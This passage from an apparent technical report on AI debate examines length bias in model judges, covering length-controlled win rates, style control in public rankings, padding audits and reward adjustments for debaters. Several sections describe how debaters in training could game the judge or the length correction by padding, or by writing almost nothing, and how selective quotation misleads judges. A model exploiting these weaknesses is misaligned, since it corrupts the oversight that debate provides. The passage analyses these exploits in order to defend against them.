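0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.65.

Judge accuracy is 95% when a skilled debater on the correct side chooses the quotations the judge reads, but 55% when the other side chooses them, even though every quotation is genuine.

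Retrieval can reduce this risk by adding source text that neither debater selected. A program could show the same fixed amount of text before and after each disputed quotation, whichever side quoted it. Each debater could also nominate one passage that the judge must see. These measures would help with quotations taken out of context, but not with a decisive passage that neither side had noticed. If the source is short enough, it may be better to show all of it. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, even weak model judges were most accurate when they read the article themselves.

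Summaries are riskier because they not only select from the debaters' words but also replace them. A summary can turn a precise refutation into "the two sides disagree about the date," and the judge cannot tell from it that one side proved its point. A summary written by a debater is effectively another speech, while a third model writing it would be doing part of the judge's job, and debaters in training may learn to influence that model. Each sentence of the summary should therefore link to the passage it summarises, and both sides should be able to point out omissions before the judge decides.

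An organiser who uses summaries can audit them by having a second judge read the full transcripts for a random sample of cases. Auditing 500 of 10,000 cases this way takes about 78 hours and costs $2,700. Judges sometimes disagree even when they have read the same text, so a third judge should also read the full transcripts to measure how often this happens. If the judge with the summary disagrees with a full reader in 14% of cases, and the two full readers disagree in 9%, the summaries appear to change about 5% of verdicts, with a margin of error of roughly 4 points. If those changes mostly favour one speaking position, or the side that wrote more, the summaries are biasing the verdicts.

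## Correcting verdicts for length

Word limits reduce the difference in length between two sides but rarely remove it. An organiser may also want to use transcripts from before the limit. In both cases, the organiser can estimate what the verdicts would have been if the two sides had written the same amount.

### Length-Controlled AlpacaEval

The method comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that tests chatbots on 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares the tested model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer. Models could raise their win rates just by writing longer answers.

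Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression, which turns a sum of several effects into a probability:

P(tested model wins) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ],

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The first term is the difference in quality between the tested model m and the baseline b. In the second, d is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The third term allows for the difficulty of instruction x, which may affect the two models differently.

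The tanh function makes each extra word count for less than the one before. It is 0.76 when d is 1, 0.96 when d is 2, and never more than 1.

Once the regression has estimated these effects, the length term is set to zero:

length-controlled win rate = average of logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ].

The result still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and if one model scores 70% against another, the other scores 30%.

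To see how easily models could game the benchmark, Dubois and colleagues told several to be as concise or as detailed as possible. The table gives the models' win rates in percent.

| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, detailed | Controlled, concise | Controlled, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
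| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |

The variation between prompts, relative to the size of the scores, fell from about 25% to 10%. The improvement differed by model. The gap between concise and detailed answers shrank from 41 points to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo and almost vanished for Mixtral, but for the older GPT-4 it fell only from 13.8 points to 12.2. Some of the detailed answers may have been better, in which case a perfect correction would still leave a gap.

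The correction also brought the benchmark closer to human opinion. Dubois and colleagues compared its ranking of 38 models with the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With so few models, the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

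### Style control in public rankings

Chatbot Arena's voters turned out to favour long answers as well. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the research group behind the site added length and formatting to its ranking formula. The site used a Bradley–Terry model, which, like Elo ratings, predicts the winner from the difference between two strengths. LMSYS measured the length gap relative to the total, as

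(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

LMSYS divided the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. After rescaling the features to make them comparable, LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length and at most 0.031 for lists, headers and bold type. The length coefficient means that an increase of one unit in the rescaled length difference raises the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 56%. Controlling for length alone moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 15th, and controlling for formatting too moved it to 18th.

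People also favored longer answers, yet correcting AlpacaEval for length brought its ranking closer to theirs. This suggests that the model judge had relied on length even more than people did.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found a similar pattern in votes from users of its chat application. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth. The ranking formula also showed that users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspected that people associate a wait with more careful thought. But loading time could be a proxy for something the formula left out, as Scale AI acknowledged, and so could length.

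These coefficients may not carry over between tasks. LMSYS's project later became a company, LMArena, now called Arena. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, the style coefficients for ordinary chat were fairly stable over time. But according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company went back to an uncorrected ranking for search tools in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently. Debate organisers therefore need to estimate the effect from debates.

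In May 2026 Arena also began to adjust some votes for a preference for the answer on the left, and for an advantage that models had when earlier answers in the conversation came from the same company. In July it added a ranking that gives factual accuracy a 25% weight, based on more than 2 million labelled claims. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains that style control estimates how much presentation sways voters, while the new ranking uses direct checks for errors in the answers.

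### A regression for debates

A debate differs from a chatbot comparison because the organiser assigns each side an answer, and the side with the correct answer should usually win. The regression therefore needs a term for correctness:

P(A wins) = logistic[(s_A − s_B) + κc + λg].

Here s_A and s_B are the two debaters' strengths. The value of c is +1 if A defends the correct answer and −1 if B does, so κ measures how much defending the correct answer helps. The gap g is A's word count minus B's, divided by the standard deviation of such gaps, and λ is the length coefficient. The organiser can add terms for which side speaks last and which comes first in the prompt. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a free software package released in December 2025, can fit such models.

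Take an invented debater that wins 65% of its debates while writing one standard deviation more than its opponents. The regression gives λ = 0.8. The adjustment works on log-odds, the quantity inside the logistic function:

1. A win rate of 65% corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62.
2. The extra length contributed 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.
3. Without it, the log-odds are 0.62 − 0.8 = −0.18.
4. The adjusted win rate is 1 / (1 + e^0.18), or about 45%.

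The debater looked stronger than its opponents, but the regression predicts that it would lose slightly more than half of its debates at equal length.

That conclusion depends on the shape of the length term. With the tanh from Length-Controlled AlpacaEval, the extra length contributes 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and the adjusted win rate is 50%. To choose between the two shapes, the organiser can plot wins against the length gap and check whether the curve flattens at large gaps.

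The calculation also assumes that the debater is equally likely to win every debate. Suppose the debater wins 85% of the time with the correct answer and 45% with the wrong one, which still averages 65%. Adjusting the two rates separately with the linear term gives 72% and 27%, which average 49%. The organiser should therefore adjust each debate's predicted probability before averaging, as Dubois and colleagues did.

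The same regression can estimate judge accuracy at equal length. If a judge is right 77% of the time when the correct side writes one standard deviation less than the wrong side, the log-odds of a correct verdict are 1.21. Adding back the length effect of 0.8 gives 2.01, which corresponds to 88% accuracy at equal length.

### When the longer side has better evidence

All these figures hold only if the whole length effect is bias. In ordinary debates, part of the effect comes from the extra evidence in longer speeches, and removing that part would lower the rating of a debater that wrote more because it had found more evidence.

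*Play Favorites* (2025) shows how large this problem can be. Model judges gave higher scores to longer answers, but the link effectively disappeared once the regression included human scores for the same answers. Judging by those human scores, the longer answers in that data mostly deserved their higher scores. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* reaches a related conclusion from controlled experiments. It divides a win rate into a part that doesn't depend on length, such as correctness, and a part that reflects the amount of information, and finds that length affected the verdict through the second part.

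A judge of chatbots may reasonably prefer an answer that covers more ground. But a judge of a factual debate only needs the evidence that decides the dispute, so some of the information that would improve a chatbot's answer would be a distraction.

The organiser can avoid much of the problem by estimating λ from padded transcripts. In the invented audit described earlier, the judge was right 94% of the time when the correct side was padded and 76% when the wrong side was. The corresponding log-odds are 2.75 and 1.15, so the length coefficient is

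(2.75 − 1.15) / 2 = 0.80

for each doubling of one side's length. The organiser then has to convert this to the units of the regression.

In the 65% example, suppose one standard deviation of extra length has an effect of only 0.3 when it is padding, compared with 0.8 in ordinary debates. The remaining 0.5 probably reflects evidence. Removing only the 0.3 leaves log-odds of 0.32, or a win rate of 58%, so the debater is still better than its opponents. Using 0.3 instead of 0.8 changes the corrected win rate by 13 points, more than the choice between a linear term and a tanh does.

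If the organiser has no padded transcripts, they can add the difference in verified quotations to the regression. This controls for some of the effect of evidence, but a debater may also use its extra words for a good rebuttal that contains no quotation. LMSYS acknowledges the same weakness in style control. Its voters compared answers whose length was not randomly assigned, and it hoped to run randomised trials.

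### Debaters that write the same amount

Two copies of one model, with the same prompt, usually write speeches of similar length. When win rates are near 50%, the margin of error on the effect of a single extra word is roughly

1.96 / [σ × √(0.25n)],

where σ is the standard deviation of the gap in words and n is the number of debates. With 400 debates and a standard deviation of 100 words, the margin is 0.2 per 100 words, which is small enough to detect an effect of 0.8. If the standard deviation is only 10 words, the margin is 2.0 per 100 words, and the estimate is useless. Restoring the original precision would take 40,000 debates.

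Verdicts on speeches this similar in length hardly need correcting. With a coefficient of 0.8 per 100 words, a 10-word gap raises the longer speech's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 52%. It is risky to apply a coefficient from these debates to others where the gap is much larger.

If one of two different models always writes about 100 words more than the other, the regression can't separate the effect of skill from the effect of length. The organiser needs each debater to write at several lengths. Khan and colleagues did this in a separate tournament on speech length by instructing both models to write 100, 200 or 300 words per speech.

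*Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) reports that length-controlled win rates need about 400 items per comparison. In its translation tests, the corrected and raw rates differed by only one or two points. Debates with larger differences in length could need a bigger correction.

### Individual verdicts

An adjusted win rate describes a group of debates. If the regression predicts that judge accuracy would rise from 85% to 88% at equal length, three more verdicts in every hundred should be right, but the regression doesn't identify which ones.

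When a judge gives a probability, an organiser could adjust each verdict separately. Suppose the judge gives the longer side a 60% chance of being right, and that side wrote one standard deviation more. Subtracting 0.8 from the log-odds reduces the probability to 40% and reverses the verdict. But the deduction is the same whether the extra words contained a decisive quotation or three repetitions of the opening statement. Sending such cases to a second judge, ideally with the repetition removed, is safer.

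### Debaters in training

Correcting win rates for length after a training run doesn't change what the debaters learned during it. If the reward still comes from the uncorrected verdict, a debater can get a higher reward by writing longer arguments.

The organiser can adjust the verdict for length before calculating the reward. If the judge gives 75% to a side that wrote one standard deviation more, removing a length effect of 0.8 in log-odds reduces that side's reward from 0.75 to 0.57. This adjustment applies to any difference in length between the two sides, whereas the penalty that Kenton and colleagues used applied only to words over a fixed limit.

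A debater can exploit this adjustment by writing too little. Dubois and colleagues found the same weakness in their benchmark when they cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only the good answers that were about as long as the baseline's. The shortened answers nearly always lost, so the regression attributed the losses to length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They then added a penalty on large values of φ, which made the regression attribute losses to quality first. The length-controlled rate fell to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

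A side with a very weak case might have a 10% chance of winning with a full speech and an 8% chance if it writes almost nothing. The near-empty speech is two standard deviations shorter than the opponent's, so a linear correction adds 1.6 to the side's log-odds and raises its reward to 0.30. With the tanh, the reward is only 0.16, so a curve that flattens out is safer in training. That is still above 0.10, so a minimum length would also help.

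The organiser should repeat the padding audit during training. A coefficient estimated at the start may be wrong once the debaters change how they write or produce speeches longer than any in the original data.

### Matching lengths

An organiser can compare only debates in which both sides wrote about the same amount, without modelling the effect of length or assuming its shape. However, this can discard most of the data. If 80 of 400 debates qualify and a debater wins 60% of them, the margin of error is almost 11 points, compared with 5 for the full set. The matching debates may also be unusual. For example, both sides may write little when the question is easy.

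A less wasteful method is to calculate a debater's win rate separately for debates in which it wrote more than its opponent and debates in which it wrote less, then average the two. Dubois and colleagues compared this method with their regression and with a third method, which divides the win rate by a function of the average length gap.

| Method | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation between concise and detailed prompts | Points gained by truncating bad answers |
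|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Dividing by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Averaging longer and shorter cases | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Averaging did worst under truncation because the score depended heavily on a small group of answers. If a debater writes more than its opponent in only five debates, those five count for half of its score.

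Matching speeches by length works better before the judge sees them. Khan and colleagues' debaters already wrote many drafts of each speech, so a program could choose one draft from each side that are similar in length. The debaters would then see and reply to only the chosen speeches. This keeps all the debates, although the best draft on one side may have no draft of similar length on the other.

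### Telling the judge to ignore length

Changing the judge's prompt takes almost no effort. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length, or cutting the longer answer to at most 120% of the shorter one's length. In debates, cutting has the same drawbacks as truncation under a word limit.

The evidence on correcting length bias through instructions is discouraging. Lukassen and colleagues told their judges to ignore length, yet all five general-purpose judges from 2026 marked down the clearer answer when it was padded. The experiment had no version without the instruction, so the judges might have done worse without it, or the instruction might have biased them against long answers. Telling a judge that already marks down padded answers to penalise length could make that bias worse.

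An organiser can test whether the instruction helps a particular judge by running the padding audit with and without it. The instruction is useful only if it brings the padded side's win rate closer to 50% and the judge still notices when the decisive evidence is missing.

### Rewriting both sides to equal length

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested rewriting on news summaries. Four models summarised 200 science articles, and four model judges compared the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons in which the judge made a consistent or clear choice, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer.

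The researchers then required each summary to be about 10% as long as its article. When given only a word count, the best model came within a tenth of the target on 60% of its first drafts, and the worst on 7%. A program therefore counted the words in each draft, reported the difference from the target and prompted the model to try again, up to 100 times. Only four of the 800 summaries failed to reach the target range.

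After rewriting, the longer summary won 57% of the time, and the average length gap between winner and loser was about one word. That gap can hardly explain the win rate, so longer summaries may also have had slightly better content. If so, they deserved some of their original 74% win rate. Zarei and colleagues had no independent measure of quality, so the experiment shows that length mattered less after rewriting, but not that the verdicts became more accurate.

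The judges also showed position bias when the summaries were equal in length. When they had to pick a winner, they chose the same position in both orders in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt, and usually favoured the summary next to the article. Allowing ties and having the judge assess several criteria before deciding reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. An organiser who makes debate speeches equal in length should therefore also check for position bias.

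Rewriting is riskier in a debate than in a summary. A rewritten speech may lose the qualification that makes a claim true, and a reply may refer to a sentence that no longer exists. To avoid these problems, each debater should revise its own speech before the opponent sees it. The program should give feedback only on the word count and then verify the quotations again. Shortening the longer speech is also better than expanding the shorter one, because expansion adds the padding that the organiser is trying to remove.

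### Reward models that discount length

A reward model is trained to predict which answers people prefer, and its scores then serve as the reward for training another model. Dubois and colleagues describe two earlier projects, from 2023 and 2024, that trained a reward model to predict length and quality together, and separated the two predictions to get a quality score meant to be unrelated to length.

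This requires access to the judge's training, which an organiser who uses a commercial model doesn't have. It would suit the original plan for debate, in which Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict human verdicts. Without it, a model that learned from people who favour longer speeches would learn the same preference. But training a quality score to be unrelated to length could, like the regression, also remove credit for the evidence that longer speeches tend to contain.

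*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) tests a way to control answer length when training the answering model. On the hard prompts of Arena-Hard-v2, an automatic chatbot benchmark, a model trained this way scored 20.4 before the benchmark's own length correction and 17.3 after. A model trained without length control wrote much longer answers and scored 16.6 after the correction. Controlling length therefore didn't reduce quality on this benchmark, though the 0.7-point difference is small.

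An organiser can also correct for a judge's errors without modelling length. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compares a model judge's choices with human choices on a small sample, then uses the judge's error rates to correct the win rates estimated from its choices on the remaining cases. With a tenth of the data as the sample, the correction reduced the error in the estimated win rates of all six models tested. In debate, questions with known answers could replace the human choices. The correction would cover every kind of error at once, but it would fail if the wrong side wrote more in the real cases than in the sample.

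### Testing a correction on debates

A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no debate experiment that corrects its verdicts for length. Debate researchers have instead used word limits, equal total lengths for debate and consultancy, and penalties for long speeches. The closest experiment, *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), varied argument length from 30 to 300 words. Most of its small judge models made the fewest confident mistakes at 90 to 120 words. With longer arguments, some models made more of these mistakes and others made about the same number. These results could help an organiser choose a word limit, but they don't show how to adjust a verdict when one side has written more.

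Debate is a good setting for testing a length correction because the organiser can run the equal-length debates whose results the regression is meant to predict. The organiser first fits the regression to debates with unequal speeches and records each debater's adjusted win rate and the adjusted judge accuracy. The same debaters then argue the same questions again, with a program that holds both sides to the same length.

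In the 65% example, the coefficient from ordinary debates predicted a 45% win rate at equal length, and the one from padded transcripts 58%. With 400 new debates, the margin of error is about 5 points, small enough to tell the two predictions apart. A result near 58% would mean that the ordinary coefficient had removed credit for real evidence. But if both sides must write the same amount, the longer side may drop some of its evidence, which would lower its win rate for reasons unrelated to bias. The organiser should therefore count the verified quotations in both sets of debates before deciding which coefficient to trust.
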